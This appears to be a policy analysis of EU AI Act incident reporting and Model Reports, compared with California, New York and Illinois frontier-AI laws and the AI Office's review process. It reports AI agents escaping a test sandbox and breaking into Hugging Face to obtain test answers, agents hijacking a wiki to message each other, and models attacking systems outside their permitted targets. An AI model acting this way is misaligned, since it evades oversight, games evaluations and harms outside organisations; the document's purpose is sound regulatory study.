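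Two of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 illustrate the uncertainty. In one, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has shown any measurable harm, so no deadline clearly applied. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when. Outside researchers, not OpenAI's own monitoring, had discovered the incident, and the company's leaders had known about it for weeks before speaking about it publicly.

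The other incident is known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

### The Hugging Face break-in and unreleased models

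The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raised a further problem, because the model with the largest confirmed role was not on the market. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products and put the agents in a sandbox without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, apparently without human instruction.

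HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face. One of the company's systems processed a malicious dataset and, in doing so, ran the intruders' code. The intruders took control of a server, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its models' role on 21 July. OpenAI says it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. If it learned of its models' involvement on 16 July, a five-day deadline would have ended on 21 July, however long the intrusion had already lasted. The rule therefore gives a provider with poor monitoring more time after an escape than a provider that notices it immediately.

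OpenAI also told the AI Office about the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, Herbosch (2026) finds that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. One likely reason is that the duties in Article 55 start when a model goes on the market. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models involved as unreleased. If that model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it did not have to report the incident.

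The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. Until a court or a change in the law settles the question, a provider could argue in good faith that it never meant to run a real-world test. The argument seems weak, because the exclusion presumably assumes that a test inside a company does not harm outsiders. Andrš's warning that in-house models may fall under the Act is also less relevant to a model used purely for research than to one that helps run a product.

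Signatories have less room for such arguments because they have promised to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code's recitals includes development before release. The Code is voluntary, and companies are free to promise more than the law requires. That is a reply to any signatory who argues that the Code is only a way to comply with the Act and cannot create duties that the Act excludes.

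The Model Report has the same gap, since it is due only on release. The AI Office may still learn something about an unreleased model indirectly, because a serious incident with a similar model is a reason to update the reports on models already on sale. After an escape like the one in July, a provider would have to consider whether its released models could do the same. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessments after their incidents. This works less well if the unreleased model is much more capable, because the provider can then say that its released models are not similar to it.

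Escapes from tests are unlikely to remain rare. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents, and that a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during one of Google's cybersecurity tests. The model found information online and guessed login details that it believed were within the scope of the test.

Arnold and Llerena expect developers to continue to use their strongest models internally before outsiders can, often with fewer safeguards. They want reporting rules to cover those models, and they favour regular reports because tying reports to releases can tempt companies to rush their assessments. A company could limit the reporting burden by sending a short notice while it is still containing an incident and giving the details later.

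The six-month update would be a convenient place for Model A's developer to report on its most capable internal model. A few pages could cover what the model can do, how the developer confines it, and whether it has ever escaped. The AI Office could then ask for a better sandbox before an incident occurs.

### What the AI Office and the public can read

The AI Office gets the full report, apart from any redactions required by national security laws "to which Signatories are subject", which seems to include laws outside the EU. If US secrecy rules prevent an American company from sending the AI Office its test questions on nuclear weapons, the company could run a second test with unclassified questions and report that one in full, because the Code accepts substitute tests for classified material. The Code does not expressly require companies to mark each redaction and name the law behind it,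 but they should, so that officials know something is missing and can ask about it.

For Model A, the developer must keep the more detailed records under Measure 10.1 for ten years, until at least 1 March 2037. These records include a description of how the model fits into larger AI systems. The developer must also keep track of its key decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods, but it need not collect these in one place until the Office asks.

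The ten-year rule comes before the paragraph on key decisions, so read literally, it may not cover records of those decisions. A careful developer would keep them for ten years anyway, because if criminals used Model A in a major attack in 2031, investigators would want to know whether anyone had objected to its release in 2027. Incident records have a separate minimum of five years.

Under Measure 10.2, the provider must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary describes the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. The provider may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

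The provider is the first to judge whether a summary is necessary, and it may prefer to publish nothing. Model A's developer would struggle to justify that. Hospitals and software companies could fix their vulnerabilities sooner if they knew a model with this much hacking ability was on sale. Companies that build on Model A need to know that its safeguards depend on identity checks, because a product in which thousands of users share one account could defeat the safeguards.

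The main reason to publish more than a summary is that outsiders find things that companies and regulators miss. Arnold and Llerena point out that academics, sceptics, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors asked useful questions about the Hugging Face break-in, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether there had been earlier warning signs. Other developers can also use the published details to check their own sandboxes for the same weakness. If publication is voluntary, a company that reveals a problem attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet, so a common rule would be fairer to companies that disclose problems.

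Publishing a full Model Report would help attackers, because it can contain successful jailbreaks, records of a model exploiting unknown vulnerabilities, and a list of missing security measures. Rivals could learn about the developer's training methods and its plans for the next six months. Confidentiality may also make developers more candid. A developer that expects journalists and competitors to read its failure conditions has a reason to make them vague, which would make the report less useful to the AI Office too.

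These objections apply to some parts of the report much more than others. Model A's developer could publish its risk limit, its estimates, how it tested the safeguards and how often they failed, without including any working jailbreaks. It could withhold details of a vulnerability until the software's maintainers had fixed it, and then publish them.

Some passages are harder to decide about, such as the one on second accounts, which is the weakest part of the developer's argument. Publishing it would show attackers a weakness to exploit, although most of them would probably try a second account anyway. Outside experts on identity fraud might know how easy it is to open one, so publishing the passage would probably do more good than harm, as long as the developer does not reveal how its checks detect false identities.

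## Using the same evidence for other governments

A developer that sells Model A in Europe will probably sell it in the United States too. Three American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and the White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies. Repeating the hacking tests for each authority would waste weeks of specialist work, so the developer should keep one set of test results and use it for all of them. But it can't send every authority the same document, because the American laws define the risk differently and require much of the material to be public.

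### The American rules

California's law, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws, defines a *frontier model* as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A company must publish a *transparency report* by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. If the company had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, the report must also summarise its assessments of *catastrophic risk*, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. These large companies must also publish and comply with a *frontier AI framework*, which resembles the Framework under the Code.

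New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The bill text (New York State Senate, 2026) lists the same ten topics for the framework as California's law, but the company must describe "in detail" how it handles them, rather than how it "approaches" them. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new law.

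The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed in July 2026. It takes effect on the same day as New York's law, but gives large developers until 1 January 2028 to publish a framework and start yearly outside audits. The section on transparency reports has no such delay, so it appears to apply from 2027. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out that neither of the earlier state laws requires such an audit.

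The White House accord is much less detailed. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since agreed on dates, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for reporting findings, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor has checked anything.

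| | EU (Code) | California | New York | Illinois | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Voluntary |
| Trigger | Placing a systemic-risk model on the EU market (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | Deploying a model above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | As in California, if the company develops, deploys or operates the model in New York | As in California | Signing the accord |
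| Risks | Four specified risks and any others the provider identifies | Three kinds of catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California | Model safety in general |
| Document | Framework and Model Report | Framework and transparency report | The same, and a disclosure statement | The same as New York, and an audit report | Roadmap and internal standards |
| Recipient | AI Office | The public; Office of Emergency Services for internal use and incidents | The public; new office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; state emergency management agency and attorney general | The board committee reviews compliance |
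| Public part | Summary where necessary | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | As in California | The same, and a redacted audit report with a summary | Roadmap |
| Internal use | Partly; Model Report due only on release | Yes, normally every three months | Yes, normally every three months | Yes, normally every three months | No specific deadline |
| Outside check | Outside tests of the model by default | None required | None required | Yearly audit of the company's compliance | External auditor, with no completion date |
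| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | None |

The EU's maximum penalty is much larger than California's. For a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover, it is €300 million, so preparing the evidence mainly for California and adapting it for the AI Office afterwards would make little financial sense.

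The outside checks also differ more than the table might suggest. Under the Code, an outside evaluator tests what the model can do. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on frameworks, transparency reports and the audit itself, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor could confirm that Model A's developer ran every test in its framework without noticing that the tests were too easy. An evaluator who shows that the model solves 51 hacking tasks may never learn whether the board saw the result. A developer needs both checks, preferably from different organisations, because an auditor that had also run the tests would be checking its own work.

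In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. It's less clear what standard the accord's auditors have to meet. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assessment firm calls this part of the accord a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells such services and would gain from stricter rules.

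### Model A's cyber evidence in America

Model A has so far been trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At that size it needs a Model Report in the EU, but its developer would not have to publish a transparency report in any of the three states. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the American threshold, so another 7 × 10^25 FLOP would bring the model up to it. The comparison assumes that Model A was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP from the start, that its test results and its release date of 1 March 2027 are unchanged, and that its developer has more than $500 million in revenue and has signed the White House accord.

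The developer's first problem is the definition of catastrophic risk, which is the same in all three states. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyber-attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
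- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Harmful manipulation is not on this list, and cyber offence is only partly on it. The developer's four cyber scenarios for the AI Office all involve people who misuse Model A. A scenario in which a gang directs each attack probably falls outside the American definition, however much damage the attacks do.

The lone attacker is a harder case. Suppose he gives the model a list of hospitals in the evening and checks the results the next morning. The attorney general could argue that nobody supervised the attack. The developer could reply that a human chose the targets and could have stopped the model at any time. The laws do not define "meaningful", so a careful developer would treat the scenario as covered.

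The size of the harm differs too. Model A's developer gave a cautious estimate of 0.09 attacks a year that cause at least €10 million in damage, while the American threshold is roughly a hundred times higher. If attacks that are a hundred times as costly are also a hundred times as rare, the estimate for the American threshold is 0.0009 attacks a year, or about one in 1,100 years. If they are only ten times as rare, it is 0.009, or about one in 110 years. The developer's test results can't show which assumption is closer to the truth, so it would need data on the costs of past attacks. It should publish the assumption it uses with the estimate.

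The test results need no such conversion. In the main cyber test, Model A found and exploited flaws without human help, which is close to what the state laws describe. The 60 failed attempts on a well-defended network are also relevant, because an attack that causes $1 billion in damage would probably have to get through good defences. The 200 runs in which Model A could have attacked a system outside its permitted target, and did so four times, are relevant too. In the Model Report, those runs would mainly support the part on loss of control. In a transparency report, they also belong in the part on cyber-attacks, because an agent that attacks the wrong system while its user is asleep fits the definition better than any of the four misuse scenarios.

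| Authority | Reuse unchanged | Rewrite | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Test scores with their intervals, the outside team's result, failure rates of the safeguards | Risk estimate, for larger attacks without human oversight; public summary without working jailbreaks | Scenario in which a user's agent attacks on its own; regular summary on internal use |
| New York | The same | The same, with more detail in the framework | The same, and a disclosure statement on owners and contacts, renewed every two years |
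| Illinois | The same | The same, with the summaries in machine-readable form | The same, with the disclosure statement renewed yearly and an audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | Records of how the developer tests and monitors its safeguards | Description of safeguards, as a roadmap and minimum standards | Auditor's findings; board committee's review |

The developer can include the transparency report in a system card, so it does not need a separate public document for each state. These laws therefore now set the minimum content of a system card for the companies they cover. A system card still needs much less detail than a Model Report. The developer has to summarise its assessments and results, but none of the state laws requires random samples from each test or a description of the elicitation.

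In all three states, the developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. The same practice would suit the few redactions that the Code allows.

The public summary also has to agree with the confidential report. The state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose the developer tells the AI Office that its cautious estimate is just under the limit and depends on identity checks that it could not fully test, but tells the American public that "extensive testing found no significant cyber risk". If the Model Report later became public, it would be strong evidence that the developer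 knew its public statement was misleading. Writing both documents from the same table of results makes a contradiction less likely.

#### Internal use and incidents

The American laws are stricter than the Code about models used only internally. A large developer has to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In New York, the new office must agree to the other schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records laws, so the developer can be fairly candid in them. Read literally, the laws don't require a summary from a developer that made no assessment, but its framework must describe how it assesses this risk, and it can be fined for not following that framework.

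Little of Model A's existing evidence covers this. The tests of the chat version's filter, for example, provide no evidence about an agent that staff use to write code on the company's own servers. The developer would have to describe what such agents can reach, who monitors them and whether any has tried to get round its restrictions. Once the developer has written this description for California, it can reuse it in its six-month update for the AI Office.

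The American rules on reporting incidents cover much less than the EU's, though some of their deadlines are shorter. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for a report and California allows 15 days, although a developer has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the earlier hospital break-in example, the first EU report was due by 12 June 2027 at the latest. The attack would almost certainly not count as a *critical safety incident* under the American rules, because it cost €10 million and injured nobody. If it did count, the report would be due by 10 June in New York and 22 June in California.

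The break-in at Hugging Face probably would not have counted either. No deaths or injuries are known, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. It might still have counted under the rule on models that use deceptive techniques against their developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI's agents did escape from their sandbox, but there would have to be evidence that they deceived OpenAI and that this materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer that used the American definition to decide what to tell the AI Office would therefore miss incidents that are reportable in the EU.

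### METR's combined framework

A company's rules for all its models are easier to combine than its reports on each model. METR wrote the August 2025 version of its sample Framework mainly from the Code. In November 2025 it issued a version that also draws on California's SB 53 and is colour-coded by source. One colour marks the contents that the Code lists for a Framework, another marks METR's reading of a more general requirement in the Code, and a third marks text based on SB 53. A fourth marks example methods and good practices that don't come directly from any of these. A company can therefore see which passages it would have to revise if California changed its law.

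The combined version has a section on risk reports about internal use as well as one on Model Reports. It also has the company run quick tests long before release: at each doubling of *effective compute* (roughly, training compute adjusted for better methods), after each later phase of training, and before a new team gets access or the model gets new tools. METR adds another check before the model runs significant internal operations. Model A's developer could use these results in its American summaries on internal use, even for a model it never releases.

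METR's sample cyber tier fits the American definition quite well, because it concerns models that can carry out damaging attacks autonomously. It fits the misuse scenarios in Model A's EU report less well, because a model could fall short of the tier and still help a gang a great deal. METR suggests considering further tiers for the help a model gives human attackers. A developer that wants to use one Framework in both the US and the EU needs tiers for both autonomous attacks and help to human attackers.

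METR warns that the combined version may not fully comply with the Code and SB 53, and does not consider it state-of-the-art. The combined version also predates the Illinois law and New York's final text, so a company would have to add the yearly audit and the 72-hour deadline. Because the three states require the framework to be public, the company would need to keep sensitive details, such as how its monitoring detects attackers, in a separate version that only the AI Office receives.

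### Will the rules converge?

American lawyers disagree about how uniform the state rules are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard", while Levi and colleagues see the Illinois law as part of an emerging "patchwork". Both are partly right. The laws' definitions of catastrophic risk and lists of topics for the framework are almost identical, so one transparency report should be enough for all three states. The requirements for audits, incident deadlines and disclosure statements differ, but these are mostly separate filings that do not affect how a company tests its models.

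Convergence can give staff more time for testing, because they do not have to write up the same results four times. It also makes companies easier for outsiders to compare, because everyone reports the same things. The Illinois rule on machine-readable summaries could help with comparison, but the law does not specify a format, so each company could choose a different one. If every developer published the number of tasks, the number solved and the version tested in the same format, a researcher could compare twenty models in an afternoon.

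Governments could all settle on the least demanding version, and New York's experience gives some reason to worry. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how lawmakers replaced much of the RAISE Act with California's text. They had already dropped an audit requirement from the original bill. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the final law "narrower and less punitive" than the one that passed in June 2025. But Illinois started from the same text and added an audit, and New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's. A shared text can therefore serve as a minimum that later states build on.

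Companies' own incentives are a stronger reason for concern. In all three states, a large developer that breaks a promise in its published framework can face a penalty, and the good-faith exception covers only its statements, not the broken promise. Suppose Model A's developer promises to close, within a week, any jailbreak that others can copy, and then takes nine days to close one. It could face a penalty, while a company that had promised only to respond "in a timely manner" would run much less risk of one. If lawyers respond by writing one vague framework for use everywhere, the AI Office gets a weaker document because of a rule meant to make companies keep their promises. The Office can counter this by asking for specific commitments in the confidential version.

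Federal policy could also change what the states require. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that a December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is also considering whether to make the accord binding. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own law if that standard had equivalent rules on risk, incident reporting and independent audits. California and New York have a similar arrangement for incident reports only. The current accord would not meet Illinois's conditions, because the accord's published deadlines do not cover incident reporting.

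None of the three laws gives the same recognition to the EU's rules. A separate Illinois bill would treat a developer as complying with one of its requirements if the developer had a substantially similar safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Extending that approach to reports on individual models would save companies a lot of work, but the public could lose information because the Model Report is confidential. A state that accepted the report as a substitute should therefore still require the public summary.

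## How the AI Office assesses a report

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand more evidence from providers, test their models, restrict sales and impose fines. The law firm Freshfields explains that only the Commission, not national authorities, supervises general-purpose models, and that it entrusts this work to the AI Office.

### The powers in force

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
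|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and other information | The other information is necessary to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint experts to do so | The information from Article 91 is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk at EU level |
| 93 | Request safeguards, or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
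| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". In context, this rule probably covers answers to formal requests but may not cover a Model Report that a provider files without being asked. An official who doubts a passage in the report therefore has good reason to ask about it in a formal request rather than by email.

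The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access the Commission may demand for an evaluation. These include access to the source code, the parameters and the servers that host the model, up to the level that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the tests, which would prevent Model A's developer from training its next model on the Commission's questions.

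The point on provider compliance in the European Commission's *Article 93* mentions Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. So before requesting better safeguards for Model A, the Commission would have to evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". It can restrict sales or impose a fine without an evaluation, but those are much harsher steps. A provider with a weak report might therefore face several rounds of questions before the Commission can formally request a modest improvement.

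Before requesting information, access or measures, the AI Office may open a *structured dialogue* with the provider, which is quicker if the provider cooperates. If, during a dialogue about measures, the provider offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It must also consider the provider's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for withholding information or access. The consolidated Article 101 has no such lower tier, so the maximum fine for withholding them is the same as for breaking the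 safety rules.

The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. Signatories keep their records for ten years, so the records should usually still exist when the Commission needs them.

### Whether a model needs approval

Neither the Act nor the Code requires the AI Office to approve a Model Report before the model goes on sale. *Section 5*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's list of the Act's rules on supervising providers of general-purpose AI models, covers monitoring, alerts, information requests, evaluations, measures and procedural rights, but no licensing requirement. The Code only requires the provider to submit the report on time. If the Office does not respond to Model A's report, the developer may sell the model but may not tell customers that the EU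 has approved it.

The decision to release therefore stays with the company. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, made a similar point in an interview, saying that a company should not put its own system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026).

In an emergency, the Commission can still order interim measures under the implementing regulation before it opens formal proceedings, including one that keeps a model off the market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find, at first sight, that the provider has infringed the Act. This second condition is hard to meet before release, because a provider can argue that most of its duties under Article 55 have not started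 yet.

An emergency order also depends on the AI Office knowing about the danger in time. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Model Report may not arrive until release day. In the earlier timetable, Model A's developer notifies the Commission on 16 November 2026 and must confirm its Framework by 14 December. The Office would then have about eleven weeks before the release on 1 March 2027 to read the Framework and ask for early test results. A developer that wants to avoid difficult questions after launch could send a draft report during those weeks.

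### The scientific panel and the lead scientific adviser

The *scientific panel* is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk. The panel can send the Office a *qualified alert* about a systemic risk. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Office can evaluate a model in response to such an alert even if it could still request more information. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work, and its members can carry out evaluations themselves.

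Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. For instance, the adviser can help officials judge whether Model A's hacking tasks were hard enough. Neither the adviser nor the panel can approve a model or impose a fine.

The Commission can appoint other experts from a standing list or through a procurement procedure. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides. These checks should reduce the conflicts of interest that arise when a provider hires its own evaluator, though they also leave fewer experts to choose from.

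### An assessor's procedure

The Act and the Code say what providers must file, but not how officials should read it. The following procedure combines the legal powers with good practice:

| Step | What the assessor does | Prescribed or good practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check completeness | Compare the report with Measures 7.1 to 7.5 and with the provider's Framework | Good practice; the Code prescribes the contents |
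| 2. Trace claims to evidence | List the claims behind the decision to release, with the test, record or expert judgement that supports each one | Good practice |
| 3. Test whether the evidence suffices | Recalculate the main results and find out how large an error would reverse the decision | Good practice; the Code sets the quality standard for tests |
| 4. Compare | Read outside evaluators' findings, the provider's earlier reports and other providers' reports | Good practice; the Code requires the provider to include available outside reports |
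| 5. Request more | Ask for samples, records or access to the model | Optional; the law prescribes the form and conditions of formal requests |
| 6. Decide | Ask nothing further, open a dialogue, request measures or start proceedings for a fine | Optional; the law prescribes the conditions and the provider's right to reply |

The second step saves the most time later. A long report can contain hundreds of results, but the decision to release usually depends on a few of them. An official who works backwards from that decision can put off reading most of the report, and will also notice claims that have no evidence.

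### What an assessor would ask about Model A

Model A's developer claims that its cautious estimate of 0.09 additional major cyber-attacks a year is below its limit of 0.1. A completeness check shows that the estimate covers only one of the developer's four cyber scenarios, the lone attacker who uses the chat version. The limit applies to cyber offence as a whole, which leaves about 0.01 for the professional gang, the customer who resells access and the thieves who steal the parameters together.

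That is very little. Suppose two gangs a year seriously try to use the chat version, and each opens 20 accounts. On the developer's cautious figures, each gang would have a 98% chance of getting past the filter, monitoring would miss 12% of those that did, and the model's help would turn 10% of the remaining attempts into major attacks. The gangs would add 2 × 0.98 × 0.12 × 0.10, or about 0.02 major attacks a year, bringing the total to 0.11. The official should ask for the missing estimates first, because they could mean that the developer should not have released the model.

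An assessor who traces the claims also finds no test showing that identity checks stop people from opening second accounts, and so limit each person to about 10 tries.

To judge whether the evidence suffices, the official can calculate how far each input would have to move before the lone attacker alone reached the limit:

| Input | Developer's cautious value | Value at which the estimate reaches about 0.1 |
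|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers per year | 40 | 46 |
| Tries per attacker | 10 | 12 |
| Chance that one try gets past the safeguards | 2% | 2.3% |
| Chance that monitoring misses the attacker | 12% | 13.7% |
| Chance that the model's help leads to a major attack | 10% | 11.4% |

An increase of a fifth or less in any one input is enough, so the official should check how cautiously the developer chose each value. The developer used the upper 95% limit from its 50 staged attacks for monitoring, but used the observed rate of 20 successes in 1,000 attempts for the filter. Using the upper 95% limit for the filter too, about 2.9%, would raise the estimate to 0.12.

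The developer can reasonably answer that the 20 successes came before it retrained the filter, and that the new team's 8 successes in 1,000 attempts give an upper limit of only about 1.4% on the success rate. The 2% is therefore still cautious for the filter now in use. The official can accept it, and note that the developer would have to repeat the test if it loosened the filter.

The outside evaluator's team got Model A to solve 51 of the 100 hacking tasks, while the developer's staff got it to solve 42. The harder question is which result the expert panel had seen when it estimated the model's help at 10%. If the panel knew only about the 42 and would have raised its estimate in proportion, its figure would be about 12%, and the estimate for the lone attacker would be 0.11.

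Only the AI Office can compare Model A's confidential report with competitors' reports. If three other providers with similar products each expected more than 100 serious lone attackers a year, Model A's provider would need to explain its estimate of 40. The Office could ask for this explanation without revealing who gave the other figures.

After these four steps, the official could send a short list of requests:

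- estimates for the other three cyber scenarios, and the total;
- the instructions and test results that the panel received, and each expert's separate answer;
- the records of all 50 staged attacks, including the two that monitoring missed;
- all 200 runs in which Model A could have attacked a system outside its permitted target;
- any evidence of how easily one person can open a second account.

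The request for all 200 runs is reasonable because Model A attacked such a system in only four of them. A random sample of five runs would have had about a 10% chance of including any of the four. The developer should have supplied those four regardless, since they materially affect the understanding of the risk. The official needs the other runs to check that there were only four.

Some doubts would remain even after full answers. The outside team could not fine-tune the model, so nobody independent has tested what a criminal group could do with a stolen copy. Under Article 92, the Commission could demand access to the parameters and appoint an expert to run that test. It would have to consult the *AI Board*, which represents the member states, before the evaluation. This would be proportionate, because the test would fill a particular gap without repeating work that others had done well.

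Suppose the developer's answers put the total for all four scenarios at 0.12. The risk is then unacceptable under the developer's own Framework, so it has to restrict the model or add safeguards without waiting for an order. It might offer to limit new customers to 5 tries before suspension until it has tested its identity checks. This limit would roughly halve the estimate for attackers who use one account, but would do less against a group with many accounts. The Commission could make the offer binding and reopen a closed case if the developer broke the commitment.

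If the answers were convincing, the Office could stop asking questions. It should still record which claims it accepted and why, because the next update will arrive within six months and a different official may have to read it.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler gives that date, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports it. On 26 August, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers that week. On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies had received requests.

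The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen said the Commission left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company for failing to respond.

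The safety questions match parts of a Model Report closely:

| What the Commission asked about | Where a Model Report covers it |
|---|---|
| Protection of the model against theft by people or by AI | Security mitigations |
| Access for outside evaluators, and what providers do with outside safety recommendations | External reports and evaluators' access |
| Monitoring of how people use the model after release | Risk analysis and safeguards |

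The Commission's reason for asking is not public. Reports may have been missing or too thin, or it may have wanted formal answers on the record. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. These could help an official with the tracing step, since an employee may know that a test did not go as the report describes.

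The Commission did not name the recipients at first. According to Inside IT, Virkkunen confirmed in October that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain how their models had attacked outside organisations during tests that summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had voluntarily handed over documents before receiving a formal request, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

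In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That subject belongs in a Model Report's section on changes to the risk landscape, and the question suggests that the Office is following it across companies.

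The Commission could open investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far, because it exempts research, so the first case might settle the scope of the law before any question about the quality of a report.

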